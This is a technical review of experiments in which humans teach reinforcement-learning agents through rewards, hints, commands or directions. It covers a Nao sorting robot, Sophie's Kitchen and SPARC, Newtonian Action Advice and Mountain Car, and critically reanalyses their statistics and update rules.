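| Average per session | Small: reward only | Small: with guidance | Change | Large: reward only | Large: with guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 18 | 14 | −22% | 55 | 31 | −44% |
| Actions | 134.7 | 82 | −39% | 366.7 | 201 | −45% |
| States visited | 22 | 11.3 | −48% | 68.7 | 42.7 | −38% |
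| Total human reward | −44.7 | +16.7 | | −74.7 | +58 | |

Two of the percentages differ from those in the thesis, which does not always divide by the same baseline. It gives the time saved in the small condition as 28% because it divides the four minutes saved by the guided time of 14 minutes rather than the unguided time of 18. Its 51.5% for states in the small condition is the share that the guided robot still visited, not the reduction.

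With a consistent baseline, guidance saved a larger percentage of time and actions in the large condition, but a smaller percentage of states visited. The absolute savings were larger on all three measures, including 24 minutes compared with 4. The smaller percentage for states makes sense because guidance cannot reduce the number of ways objects look to the camera.

Much of the jump in time saved, from 22% to 44%, comes from the pace of the sessions. In the small condition, an action took about 10 seconds with guidance and 8 without it, which offset part of the saving from needing fewer actions. In the large condition, an action took about 9 seconds either way. The thesis does not explain this difference in pace, which has no obvious connection to the size of the state space. The number of actions is a better measure of learning, and the saving in actions differs by only six percentage points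 between the conditions.

Even that gap may come from how sessions ended. Each session finished with six unaided sorts, which took at least 24 actions. Guidance could not reduce that minimum, which made up a larger share of short sessions than of long ones. If the averages include these actions, as the stopping rule implies, subtracting 24 from each average leaves a saving of 48% in both conditions.

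With three sessions per condition, the six-point gap could also be chance. If one guided session in the large condition had taken 67 more actions, the two savings would have been equal. The thesis calls the effect of guidance significant but reports no statistical test. The evidence that guidance helps is more convincing than the evidence that it helps more on larger tasks, since the robot needed far fewer actions with guidance in both conditions.

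### From punishment to praise

Without guidance, the teacher's rewards added up to a negative total in both conditions, and with guidance the total was positive. The teacher followed the same rule throughout, so the total rose because the robot made fewer mistakes for the teacher to punish. The players in Sophie's Kitchen, by contrast, gave mostly positive rewards even while the agent was doing badly.

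Guidance also makes each reward more informative. If one of eleven equally likely actions is right, rating the robot's choice "good" or "bad" gives it about 0.4 bits of information. If a hint has narrowed the choice to two actions, the same rating gives it one bit and shows which action is right. A guided robot may therefore learn more from each reward as well as make better choices.

These results come from a teacher who knew the algorithm well. In a separate study for the thesis, 31 people each had ten minutes to teach a Nao to catch small robotic toys on a table, using the same algorithm with both rewards and hints. The task had only three actions and 100 states, but no participant could train it fully in that time. Even the best policy was right in only about 22% of states, whereas the researchers trained the full task within ten minutes. Everyone could give hints, so the study does not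 measure what guidance added, but it suggests that ordinary teachers would take much longer than Suay did.

### Size and noise changed together

The large condition was also noisier. A small shift in an object's position could change its measurements, so the robot might register the same magnet as a different state from one attempt to the next. In the small condition, the count of distinctive points reliably separated the two kinds of object. Any difference between the conditions could therefore come from the number of states, the noise or both.

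*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation* (2011) describes an experiment that varied task size and noise separately for an agent that learned partly by observing a mentor. Enlarging the agent's grid world by 69% increased the mentor's total benefit, while raising the noise in its actions to 40% reduced it. Noise may have worked differently for the Nao, because it affected what the robot perceived, not how it moved. The teacher could see which object was on the table, so a hint was just as good when the robot misread the picture, and noise could therefore have made guidance more valuable. A large condition with reliable measurements would have separated the effect of size from that of noise.

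### Why the saving might or might not grow

Whitehead (1991) analysed how search time grows with the state space in a simplified class of problems. Suppose reward comes only at the goal, and a random action is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. The time an unaided Q-learning agent needs to find the goal then grows at least exponentially with its greatest possible starting distance from the goal. If a critic judges the agent's actions during the search, the time grows at most in proportion to the number of states. Compared with no help at all, a teacher's help can therefore be worth far more in a large task than in a small one.

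The Nao always had a critic, because the teacher scored its actions in every condition. Guidance shortened the list of actions to try in each state, and the list was equally short in both state spaces. Guidance should therefore save about the same percentage of actions at either size, and more actions in total at the larger one. The adjusted figure of 48% at both sizes fits this, although Whitehead's result is an upper limit for idealized problems, not a prediction for this robot.

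The saving can grow if the robot stores and reuses guidance. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2019), in *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, ran a similar sorting task on a Baxter robot, with 72 or 864 states. The teacher nodded or shook his head at the robot's actions, and in half of the sessions he also used hand gestures, one for each of the robot's nine actions. The robot used the feedback to learn what the gestures meant, and it stored the gesture it had seen in each state so that the teacher did not have to repeat it.

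| Reduction with guidance | Nao, 360 states | Nao, 6,480 states | Baxter, 72 states | Baxter, 864 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 22% | 44% | 24% | 54% |
| Actions | 39% | 45% | 43% | 65% |
| States visited | 48% | 38% | 29% | 44% |

On the Baxter, the saving grew on all three measures. Najar and colleagues explain this by counting what the robot has to learn. With feedback alone, it needs a value for every action in every state, which is 72 × 9 = 648 values in the small condition and 7,776 in the large one. With gestures, it needs to learn the meaning of nine signals (9 × 9 = 81 values) and then link one signal to each state, for a total of 153 items in the small condition and 945 in the large one. Gestures therefore cut the number of items by a factor of about 4 in the small condition and 8 in the large one. The Nao's hints did not reduce how much it had to learn, because each one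 affected only the robot's next choice.

The Baxter figures have their own weaknesses. Each condition had only four sessions, and the first author did all the teaching. Sessions also ended after a fixed number of objects, whether or not the robot had finished learning, and the large condition had three rounds of objects while the small one had two. The guided robot was already competent by the extra round, which would have increased its percentage advantage. However, the robot with feedback alone had still not fully learned the large task after an hour, so the table may understate how much training it would have needed.

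In a third experiment, guidance helped once the task passed a certain size, but the benefit did not keep growing with size. Stahlhut, Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues (2015), in *Interaction is more beneficial in complex reinforcement learning problems*, trained a simulated arm to reach for targets. A simulated teacher told the arm whether its last movement had taken it further from the target. If it had, the arm undid the movement, much as Sophie did in the undo version of the kitchen game. This feedback made no clear difference to an arm with one joint. It sped up learning for arms with two or three joints, but no more for three than for two.

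Stahlhut and colleagues repeated the comparison with 22 randomly chosen combinations of learning settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of exploration. With two joints, the teacher helped under every combination, a lot when the settings were poor and hardly at all when they were good. A teacher may therefore help more on a larger task partly because good settings are harder to find. The Nao experiment used the same learning rate and discount factor for both state spaces, so it cannot show how much of the 24 minutes saved with guidance in the large condition could have been saved by better settings alone.

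## Sophie's Kitchen again: full control against feedback and hints

The sorting robots learned from researchers who knew the algorithm well. In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) returned to the kitchen game with 40 students and local residents, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Each participant taught the agent in two versions of the game. In the first, the teacher scores the agent's actions and clicks on objects to give hints, much as in Thomaz's game. In the second, called SPARC (Supervised Progressively Autonomous Robot Competencies), the agent shows which action it is about to take, and the teacher either lets it go ahead or replaces it with another.

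SPARC did better on almost every measure. Only five participants (12.5%) taught the recipe successfully with feedback and hints, which is puzzling because nearly all the players in the first kitchen study had succeeded with feedback alone.

### Two ways to teach the same cake

Senft and colleagues could not get the original source code, so they rebuilt the game from its published description and the online version. Their feedback version includes object hints, gaze and undo, the three features that Thomaz had added to the reward channel. As before, users cannot suggest moving left or right by clicking.

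SPARC works as follows:

1. The agent selects the action with the highest Q-value and looks at the object or location involved.
2. It waits two seconds. During that time the teacher can right-click on an object or a location to command a different action. These clicks cover every action, including movements.
3. If she gives a command, the agent carries it out and receives a reward of 0.5. If she does nothing, the agent carries out its own proposal and receives 0.25.
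4. The agent updates the Q-value of the action it has carried out. The value of a rejected proposal stays the same.

The teacher therefore never gives a score. The program treats her command as strong approval and her silence as weaker approval, and converts both into numerical rewards. Both rewards are smaller than the highest score a teacher can give in the other version.

The published SPARC algorithm contains no other reward. The agent gets nothing extra for finishing the cake, and if the teacher fails to stop it from putting the spoon in the oven, it receives a reward of 0.25 for the disaster. SPARC comes closer than the earlier kitchen experiments to replacing reward with guidance, because the person supplies only guidance and the program derives the reward from it.

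### What the agent learns from silence

Both versions of the game use the same update, which differs from standard Q-learning in one place:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s,a′) − Q(s,a))

The maximum is taken over the actions in s, the state the agent has just left, whereas standard Q-learning uses the new state s′. Value therefore cannot pass back from later states to earlier ones. Senft and colleagues chose this rule so that anything the agent learned would come from the teacher, though they expected standard Q-learning to perform better.

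Suppose all Q-values start at 0, with the settings from Thomaz's game, α = 0.3 and γ = 0.75. One command raises an action's value to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The other actions in that state are still at 0, so the agent will propose the commanded action the next time it is there. Each time the teacher lets the proposal pass, the action's value rises towards a limit of 0.25/(1 − 0.75) = 1. The limit is the same for the first step of the recipe as for the last. A Q-value in SPARC therefore measures how much the teacher has approved of an action rather than estimating the reward still to come.

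Silence is an unreliable sign of approval. Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues acknowledge in *SPARC*, an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment, that a teacher who does nothing may have reacted too slowly or may not want to intervene. They argue that the method can tolerate such errors because the teacher can still correct the agent afterwards.

The update rule supports this for occasional lapses. If the teacher lets a wrong action pass once, its value rises to 0.075. A single command for the right action then raises that action's value to about 0.17, which puts it ahead. After three lapses in the same state, the wrong action's value is about 0.21 and one command raises the right action's value only to about 0.20, so the teacher has to give the command twice. SPARC has no negative rewards, so the teacher can't lower the wrong action's value, only raise another above it.

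The teacher's lapses can also put the agent in a loop. If she lets it move left and then right again, it earns 0.25 for each move and has reason to repeat both. It will go back and forth until she steps in. She has to watch constantly, because each proposed action goes ahead unless she stops it.

### Forty teachers, three sessions with each version

Half of the participants taught the feedback version three times and then SPARC three times, and the other half taught them in the opposite order. Every session began with an untrained agent and lasted until the participant declared it ready or 25 minutes had passed. The agent then had one run to bake the cake alone, while the program ignored all clicks.

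Senft and colleagues scored this run from 0 to 6, with one point for each main step of the recipe, from putting the bowl on the table to putting the tray in the oven. The score measures the final policy, and Thomaz's tables include no figures for that.

The workshop paper gives the medians for the first session, when each participant had used only one version:

| Median, first session | Feedback and hints | SPARC |
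|---|---|---|
| Steps completed alone, out of 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Teaching time, minutes | 16.3 | 8.97 |
| Failures during teaching | 9 | 3 |
| Clicks and scores from the teacher | 248 | 141 |

Most agents scored either 0 or 6, so the medians describe typical outcomes better than averages would. SPARC scored significantly higher in every comparison between the groups, whichever version people had used first. Practice did not significantly change the scores with either version.

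Senft and colleagues count 79 successful trials with SPARC. If a trial means a session, that is 79 out of 120, so about a third of the SPARC sessions also ended without a cake.

The difference in teacher effort is less certain than the difference in scores. People gave fewer inputs with SPARC overall, but after a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was significant only in the second and fourth of the six sessions. Dividing the median number of inputs by the median time suggests that people gave about 15 or 16 inputs a minute with either version, so they probably gave fewer with SPARC mainly because they finished sooner.

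Teaching times fell with practice in both versions:

| Median teaching time, minutes | First session with this version | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback and hints, taught first | 16.3 | 7.44 | 6.17 |
| Feedback and hints, taught after SPARC | 9.36 | 5.18 | 3.01 |
| SPARC, taught first | 8.97 | 3.57 | 2.49 |
| SPARC, taught after feedback and hints | 3.97 | 2.45 | 1.53 |

Teaching time probably fell for different reasons in the two conditions. SPARC teachers became faster while their agents kept baking cakes. With feedback and hints, sessions got shorter but scores stayed low, and Senft and colleagues suspect that people lost motivation after failing the first time. Sessions that ended because the teacher gave up still count as short, so the times understate SPARC's advantage.

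The clearest evidence on safety during learning is that SPARC agents had significantly fewer failures in all the comparisons. In the last SPARC session, both groups had a median of 0 failures and a full score of 6. With SPARC, a teacher who sees the agent look from the eggs to the oven has two seconds to prevent the failure. In the feedback version, undo begins only after the agent has acted, and it cannot rescue an attempt that has already ended.

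### What an expert could do with each version

One of the researchers also taught each version five times, using the best strategy for that version. All ten agents baked the cake alone. With feedback and hints, teaching took an average of 4.5 minutes and the agents failed an average of 3.2 times, compared with 0.60 minutes and no failures with SPARC.

Even an expert could not prevent these failures with hints, because she could point the agent to the right object but could not choose its movements or veto an action it was about to take. Thomaz had met the same limit when she trained agents with guidance on the shortened task, and they still failed about twice each.

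According to the workshop paper, the shortest recipe takes 28 actions, so the expert's time of 0.60 minutes (36 seconds) leaves about 1.3 seconds per action. One pass through the recipe would have taken at least 56 seconds if the expert had let every proposal run through its two-second window. The expert must therefore have commanded many of the actions, and almost certainly went through the recipe only once, so one complete demonstration was enough for the agent to repeat it.

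### Why people preferred SPARC

Participants filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt, after their three sessions with each system. Higher scores mean a heavier workload. For the first system participants used, the average was 12.9 with feedback and hints and 8.95 with SPARC. After they switched, it was 13.9 with feedback and hints and 7.44 with SPARC.

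The index averages six ratings, including frustration and how well the person felt they had performed. Most people failed with feedback and hints, which alone would have made both ratings worse. The gap therefore reflects whether the teaching succeeded as well as how much effort it took.

Of the 40 participants, 38 said they preferred interacting with the SPARC robot. Half of all participants explained their preference with words such as "control" or "command", which the question had not suggested. Some were frustrated that the other version let them direct only part of the agent's behavior.

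Ten participants nevertheless found feedback and hints the more natural way to interact. One said that the robot "thinks for itself", and another that people learn faster from their mistakes. Senft and colleagues conclude that people who teach robots care more about getting the task done than about resembling a human teacher. They rightly call the evidence for a preference for control partial. Almost everyone compared a version that usually worked with one that usually didn't, so it is hard to tell whether they wanted control or just success. Limiting the comparison to people who had succeeded with both versions would be more informative, but at most five would qualify.

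### Why so few succeeded with feedback and hints

In the first kitchen study, one player in 18 failed to teach the task, though Senft and colleagues give the figure as one in 13. On either count, more than nine in ten succeeded without guidance, gaze or undo. Almost nine in ten failed in the rebuilt game, which offered all three.

Part of the gap may come from different standards of success, since Senft and colleagues counted only a complete cake, made in one unaided run, as a success. The time limit matters less, because the median first session with feedback and hints ended almost nine minutes before the limit.

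Senft and colleagues first point to the participants' backgrounds. The 40 teachers in their study rated their own familiarity with machine learning at 1.8 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. The MIT players averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is higher even after adjusting for the different scales. But the MIT ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so several of those players must have known little about the subject. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal described them as "untrained subjects". If familiarity were decisive, more than one of the MIT players should have failed.

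Senft and colleagues consider inconsistent rewarding the most important explanation. Participants often did not reward correct actions, so the agent could not learn those steps. The researchers cite Kaochar and colleagues (2011), who found feedback poorly suited to teaching a policy from scratch and better for refining one already learned from demonstrations. But the MIT players were also inconsistent. They praised the agent while it was making mistakes, used rewards as hints, and, according to the MIT Media Lab, changed how they gave rewards as their understanding of the agent changed. Their agents still learned the recipe, so inconsistency alone is not enough to prevent learning.

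The purely greedy action rule is a weak candidate explanation. Senft and colleagues used it because the original article did not give the settings for softmax, which they think Thomaz used. But the rule in Thomaz's thesis was already close to greedy, and on the Nao a mostly greedy rule sped up learning. A purely greedy rule could still do harm once an agent has learned something wrong, because it never tries a lower-valued action by chance. Senft and colleagues saw agents get stuck in cycles while their teachers kept trying the same unsuccessful remedy.

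The change to the update is a stronger candidate because it removes the agent's protection against missed rewards. Suppose a recipe has two consecutive steps, each with a penalty of 0.04. On the first pass, the teacher guides the agent through both steps but rewards only the second, with +1. The first step's Q-value becomes −0.012 and the second's becomes 0.288. On the next pass, the teacher guides the agent through the first step and again forgets to reward it.

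Under standard Q-learning, the second step's value now counts towards the first, whose Q-value rises to −0.012 + 0.3 × (−0.04 + 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.012), or about 0.044. The agent will take the first step unaided. Senft and colleagues' update leaves out the second step's value, so the first step's Q-value falls to about −0.020. An agent on its own will then prefer any untried action in that state, since those are still at 0. It will not learn to take the first step unaided until the teacher rewards that step, however often she guides the agent through it.

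A recipe of at least 28 actions gives a teacher many chances to leave such gaps. If she had a 95% chance of eventually rewarding each necessary step, independently of the others, she would cover all 28 only 24% of the time. With a 93% chance per step, that falls to about 13%, close to the share of people who succeeded. Real teachers can notice a gap and fill it, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that people could fail this often without teaching badly.

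The expert's results fit this account. When the expert rewarded the agent consistently, the same update and action rule produced a perfect score in all five feedback sessions. So neither the algorithm nor people's inconsistency was enough to cause failure on its own, but the two together could have been. Rerunning the feedback version with standard Q-learning and similar participants would test this directly.

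The update also makes the comparison less even, although both versions share the same learning algorithm, as Senft and colleagues stress. SPARC rewards every action automatically, so its agents have no missed rewards to make up for and lose little when value cannot pass back to earlier actions. Agents in the feedback version depend on people to reward each step. Some of SPARC's advantage may therefore come from the choice of algorithm.

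### Learning a policy or replaying commands

Senft and colleagues raise an objection to their own method, SPARC. The agent reproduces actions that the teacher has selected, so it may not need a learning algorithm and could just record her commands and play them back. This objection is serious in Sophie's Kitchen because every attempt starts from the same state and each action always has the same result, so a recording of one successful attempt would bake the cake every time. The expert's 36-second sessions suggest that the agent needed little more than a recording.

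They reply that a table of Q-values can do several things a recording cannot. For example, it can remove detours from a demonstration. Suppose the teacher commands the agent to pick up the spoon, changes her mind, has it put the spoon back, and then commands it to pick up the bowl. A recording would preserve the detour. In the table, picking up the spoon has a value of 0.15, and picking up the bowl gets 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.75 × 0.15), or about 0.18, so the agent will go straight to the bowl. The bowl's value is higher because the unusual update adds part of the best existing value in a state to a new command there.

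The table also lets the agent resume from any state on a path it has learned and combine different demonstrations from separate attempts. The teacher can let the agent act and intervene only when one of its proposals is wrong. Many participants did this, and 37.5% watched the agent complete the whole task without any commands before they started the final test. Across the 79 successful trials, participants taught the agent 47 different ways to bake the cake.

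These points show that SPARC does more than replay a recording, but a simpler learner could match most of them. A program that stored the teacher's latest command in each state would also skip the spoon, resume partway through and reproduce each teacher's own recipe, without any rewards. SPARC has no advantage in states the teacher never showed it, because its table has no useful values there. The successful tests therefore show that an agent can learn a policy from commands and approval, but not that turning the approval into reward improved the policy. A simple imitation learner like this would have been a useful third condition.

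Later work applied SPARC to tutoring children, whose responses the robot could not predict, so replaying a recording would not have been enough. *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance* (2019) describes how the robot learned to tutor from a limited number of demonstrations. Senft's (2018) thesis on the project, *Teaching Robots Social Autonomy From In Situ Human Supervision*, reports that the trained robot behaved much like one that a person fully controlled and had similar educational effects. Both improved measures of the children's play by 10 to 30% over a passive robot. This weakens the objection that SPARC merely replays a person's actions, but comparing it with a passive robot does not show whether feedback and hints could have taught the tutor equally well.

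### What changed along with control

The kitchen experiment comes closest to testing how much control guidance should give the human. A hint covers only actions that involve an object, while a SPARC command covers any action and can override one the agent has just proposed. Because both versions of the kitchen include guidance, the experiment cannot show whether guidance works better than human reward.

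Senft and colleagues argue that the two versions draw on a similar amount of information from the teacher, since one offers a wider choice of commands and the other adds scores. This is exactly right for some steps, but not for movements, which make up about a third of the recipe. In a state with seven actions, a command that names the action supplies about 2.8 bits. A hint that leaves two actions supplies about 1.8 bits, and a good-or-bad judgement between those two supplies one more, though the feedback teacher has to give both signals correctly. For a movement she cannot give the hint, and her judgement of an unguided choice among seven actions supplies only about 0.6 bits.

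The SPARC agents and the other agents differed in more than how much control the teacher had. SPARC agents showed the action they intended to take, and their teachers judged it before it happened. The other agents showed only which objects they were undecided about, and their teachers judged actions afterwards. A program always gave the SPARC agents their reward, while the other agents depended on a person who might forget to give it.

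Two more versions of the game could separate the effect of control from that of automatic reward. In one, teachers would fully control the agent but still score each action by hand. In the other, they would give only object hints, and the program would reward every action they did not undo. If agents in the hint version baked nearly as many cakes as SPARC's, manual scoring was the main problem with feedback and hints, and people needed much less control than SPARC gave them.

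## Telling the agent what to do or judging what it did

SPARC's teachers gave commands, while teachers in the other version of the kitchen game gave both scores and hints. An experiment has to separate directions from judgements to show whether directions work better. Krening and Feigh (2019) did this in *Newtonian Action Advice*, using a small rescue game. Each of 24 people taught one agent using only spoken directions, such as "left", and another using only spoken praise or criticism. Both agents also received reward from the game, so the experiment compares two kinds of human help but does not test whether either could replace that reward.

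The game, Radiation World, takes place on a grid of walls and open squares. After a radiation leak, the agent has to find an injured person who cannot move and take him to the exit while avoiding the radiation. The agent can move up, down, left or right. The player sees the whole map, which never changes.

### How the agent uses a direction

Newtonian Action Advice is the algorithm behind the agent that takes directions. Krening and Feigh compare a direction to a gentle push on a child wearing roller skates, who glides for a while and then stops. A number S sets how many steps the push lasts. At each step, the agent chooses its action as follows:

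1. If the teacher has just given a direction, the agent stores it for its current state, replacing any earlier one, and moves that way.
2. It keeps moving that way until it has followed the direction for S steps. It also stores the direction for each state it passes through, unless that state already has one.
3. After that, whenever it is in a state with a stored direction, it follows that direction.
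4. In any other state, it uses Bayesian Q-learning, a form of Q-learning that represents each Q-value as a probability distribution instead of a single number.

The agent updates its Q-values from the game's reward in every case. Krening and Feigh suggest choosing S so that a direction lasts two to eight seconds, or 4 to 16 steps in a game that runs at two steps per second.

The teacher can therefore give a direction once and change it later. But a correction replaces only the direction stored where she gives it, which can leave the agent in a loop. Suppose she has sent the agent right along a corridor, so that five squares in a row store "right". Later she says "left" at the fifth square. The agent walks back, but the other four squares still store "right". The next time it reaches the fifth square without new instructions, it steps left to the fourth, follows the "right" stored there, and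 repeats this until she intervenes.

The agent also cannot apply a direction to a similar state elsewhere on the map. *CueLearner* describes a more scalable alternative in which a second policy is trained to imitate the teacher, so that it can suggest actions in states she has never seen.

### Tests with a simulated teacher

Krening and Feigh first used a simulated teacher, a program with a list of directions for particular squares. At each step, it had a fixed probability of giving the direction for the agent's square.

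With only two directions on the list, "down" and then "right", and S = 5, the agent took the shortest route in every episode, including the first. It finished in 10 steps with a reward of 102. This is a best case because the route is two straight stretches of five squares each, which S = 5 fits exactly.

In another test, the list covered every square and each direction lasted one step. Agents given directions on 20%, 50% or 90% of steps all learned faster than an agent without a teacher, and more directions gave better results.

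The program taught the other agent with feedback based on the same list, praising moves the list recommended and criticizing all others. An agent that received feedback on 98% of steps learned more slowly than one that received directions on 20%.

A lack of information in the feedback does not explain this result. The list gives one right direction out of four for each square. An agent that remembered every judgement, never repeated an error and always repeated an approved move would need 2.5 tries on average to find the right one. An agent that gets directions on 20% of steps has to visit a square five times on average before it receives the direction for that square. An agent that followed feedback this strictly could therefore have learned faster than the agent with directions. The feedback agent in the test used Policy Shaping, which treats praise and criticism as evidence about which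 action is right. The test therefore compared two learning algorithms as well as two kinds of teaching.

The description of this test also contains an error. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, a preprint of the same study, Krening (2018) writes that the agent listens when a random number between 0 and 1 is at least as large as the set probability. Under that rule, a setting of 20% would produce directions on 80% of steps, and a setting of 98% would produce feedback on only 2%. The program probably worked correctly, because agents earned more reward as the setting for directions rose from 20% to 90%.

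### Why longer persistence sometimes hurt

Krening and Feigh also compared S = 1 with S = 5. Each square had a direction, and the agent had a 20% chance of receiving it at each step. The agent with S = 5 did better at first, but in later episodes it earned less reward and took more steps.

This was because the agent kept walking into walls. If the teacher says "right" when only two open squares lie ahead, the agent spends the other three of its five steps pushing against the wall. It also stores "right" for the last square, so it keeps pushing after the five steps until the teacher gives a new direction there. The teacher has a 20% chance of doing so at each step, so the agent wastes four more steps on average, and ten or more about one time in nine.

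Judging from the algorithm's rules, a second cause may be that a new direction overrides the stored ones for five steps, even where those are correct. For example, if the agent has stored the correct turn at a corner but the simulated teacher says "right" one square earlier, the agent goes past the turn and into the wall. This could happen in any episode, which would help explain why performance was still worse later in training.

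A person would behave differently in both situations. She would correct an agent that was walking into a wall and would have little reason to repeat a direction it was already following. People who give only a few directions also tend to choose the most important ones, as in the two-direction test. Krening and Feigh point out that they might have rejected longer persistence if they had trusted the simulation.

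### Twenty-four people teach both agents

The participants were 18 to 62 years old and included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran. None was an expert in machine learning. Krening and Feigh randomly chose which agent each person trained first. People stopped training when the agent did what they wanted or when they no longer wished to continue, then rated the experience on scales from 0 to 10.

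| Measure | Directions compared with praise and criticism | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Shorter | 0.0008 |
| Average reward | Higher | 0.0000003 |
| Steps per episode | Fewer | 0.004 |
| Number of inputs from the teacher | No significant difference | 0.26 |
| Frustration | Lower | 0.005 |
| Clarity of how the agent used the input | Higher | 0.00001 |
| Speed of the agent's response, as rated | Higher | 0.000002 |
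| Intelligence, as rated | Higher | 0.0001 |
| Performance, as rated | Higher | 0.035 |

Directions did better on every measure except the number of inputs. The difference in rated performance is the least certain. It is the only significant result in the table that would no longer be significant after a standard correction for nine tests.

Krening and Feigh did not detect a difference between the numbers of inputs (p = 0.26). They call the numbers "statistically equal" and conclude that both agents took the same effort to teach, but a study of 24 people could have missed a moderate difference. If the numbers were similar, people must have spoken more often per minute when giving directions, because those sessions were shorter.

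The method of input also favoured the agent that took directions, which had to recognize only four words. Participants could phrase praise and criticism however they liked, so after speech recognition, another program, trained on film reviews, had to classify each remark as positive or negative. Its mistakes could turn criticism into praise, and some of the feedback agent's poor results may come from such errors. Separate buttons for "good" and "bad" would have avoided the problem.

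### Whose policy earns the reward?

The higher reward is weak evidence that the agent with directions learned more. Wherever that agent has a stored direction, it follows the direction and ignores its Q-values, so its reward partly measures the teacher's policy. The feedback agent has to learn a policy from the teacher's judgements. Krening and Feigh report no final test without the teacher like the one in the SPARC experiment. Such a test would still mostly have measured the stored directions.

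The teachers' directions were far from perfect. Krening and Feigh plot average reward on a scale from −200 to −50, so both agents lost points on average, although two well-chosen directions are enough to earn 102. Even when people can see the best route on a small map, they can give a direction too late, or the speech recognition can misrecognize it.

Reward can also underrate a good teacher. In another test, four directions from the simulated teacher led the agent along a longer route that kept away from the radiation. The agent took 12 steps and earned 100 points, two points fewer than on the shortest route, which passes right next to the radiation. A teacher might well prefer the safer route despite its slightly lower score.

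Krening and Feigh designed the agent to follow this kind of preference. They argue that an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning may follow the teacher's route at first but later abandon it for one that earns more reward. Their agent keeps to the teacher's route until she changes it. This is useful when the goal is for the agent to do the task her way, in which case the designer's reward is the wrong measure of success. But it can prevent the agent from improving on its teacher when the goal is to find the best policy for a reward that everyone accepts.

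### What frustrated the teachers

In *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, Feigh and Krening (2018) report how participants explained their ratings. One person who had given criticism "felt powerless to direct future actions", especially when the agent was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another did not understand how the agent would use the criticism, and a third wanted to give it more complex advice. Feigh and Krening report that participants did not mention training time or reward as reasons for their frustration.

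In a follow-up study, 24 people with no experience of machine learning used spoken directions to teach four agents. One agent followed each direction for five steps and another for a single step. A third followed directions only some of the time, and a fourth waited two seconds before following them. People found the five-step agent the least frustrating and the delayed agent the most frustrating. Since people gave directions to all four agents, the differences in frustration came from how the agents responded.

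Some of the frustration with criticism may therefore have arisen because the agent did not visibly respond to it. Georgia Tech's *How Will People Teach Robots in the Future?*, a news article about the research, explains that people preferred giving directions because they could see the agent adjust in real time. Criticism can also have an immediate effect, as in the undo version of Sophie's Kitchen. It would have been fairer to compare the agent that took directions with one that reversed its last action when criticized.

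### How accurate are directions and judgements?

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020), in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied the teachers rather than the agents. They call judgements of the agent's last action "evaluative advice" and suggestions about its next one "informative advice". Twenty university students with no machine learning experience took part, ten giving each kind of advice.

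The students taught an agent to solve Mountain Car, a standard test problem. A car at the bottom of a valley has to reach the top of the hill on the right, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car must build up speed by going back and forth between the two slopes. The agent can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither, and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the top. The best policy is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving.

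The experimenters explained the solution to all the students beforehand. Each student then taught for one episode, with half a second at each step to press a key. One group could press "agree", which added 1 to the reward, or "disagree", which subtracted 1. The other group could press "left" or "right", and the agent always followed the suggested direction. Since both groups had two keys, neither had to rely on speech recognition or had more signals to choose from.

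Directions were correct about 95% of the time, but judgements only about 48% (p = 2 × 10⁻¹¹). Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) give the exact figures in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* and use them to model simulated teachers.

An accuracy of 48% means that the recorded judgements were almost useless. About 66% of them were positive, close to the 70% in the first kitchen study. Judgements unrelated to the agent's actions would still have been correct about 45% of the time (0.66 × 1/3 + 0.34 × 2/3) if the agent had chosen the right one of its three actions a third of the time.

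Bignold and colleagues think the main cause was delay. If a student pressed a key too late, the program applied the judgement to the agent's next action, which was often different because an untrained agent acts largely at random. A late direction was usually still correct, because the best action stays the same until the car changes direction. Students made the most errors with directions in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes, which supports this explanation.

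The large gap in accuracy may therefore depend on the task. Radiation World also has long stretches where the best direction stays the same. In Sophie's Kitchen, the right action changes at almost every step, so a late direction would often be wrong too. A program that allowed for people's reaction time might also make judgements much more accurate.

### How long people kept teaching

Students who gave directions did so on about 47% of steps, compared with 27% for those who gave judgements. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps in total. Bignold and colleagues conclude that these students were willing to help for longer, but most of the difference came from giving advice more often, since giving twice as much advice at 1.76 times the rate requires episodes only about 14% longer.

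The absolute amount of advice is unclear. Bignold and colleagues report an overall average of 9.15 steps with advice per person. If that is correct, the rates above imply that an episode lasted only about 25 steps, or 12 seconds. Even a well-controlled car normally needs around 100 steps to reach the top, so the 9.15 figure may be a misprint.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than the article suggests. Bignold and colleagues count p-values up to 0.1146 as significant because the groups were small. This unusual threshold is exactly the p-value for one of their own results, that students who gave directions rated the agent better at following advice. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the differences in accuracy and in the number of steps with advice (p = 0.037) remain significant, but the differences in the rate of advice (p = 0.11) and in the agent's rated ability do not. Most students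 in both groups were satisfied with the amount of time they had spent with the agent, so the trial gives little evidence that people enjoyed giving directions more.

### The limits of simulated teachers

Researchers can use figures from trials like this to make simulated teachers more realistic. In their 2021 experiments, Bignold and colleagues programmed one to give directions on 47% of steps with 95% accuracy, and another to give judgements on 27% of steps with 48% accuracy. These rates match the students' averages, but the programs stay silent and make errors at random. The students gave more advice near the edges of the valley, and their wrong directions were concentrated in the middle.

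This matters when an agent stores advice. Bignold and colleagues tested an agent that permanently stored and always obeyed the directions of the 95% accurate teacher. It learned quickly at first, but as wrong directions accumulated, the car could no longer gain enough speed to reach the top. The simulated teacher never gave a second direction for the same state, so it could not correct its errors. A person who saw the car get stuck could correct the agent if it accepted new directions, as Krening and Feigh's agent does.

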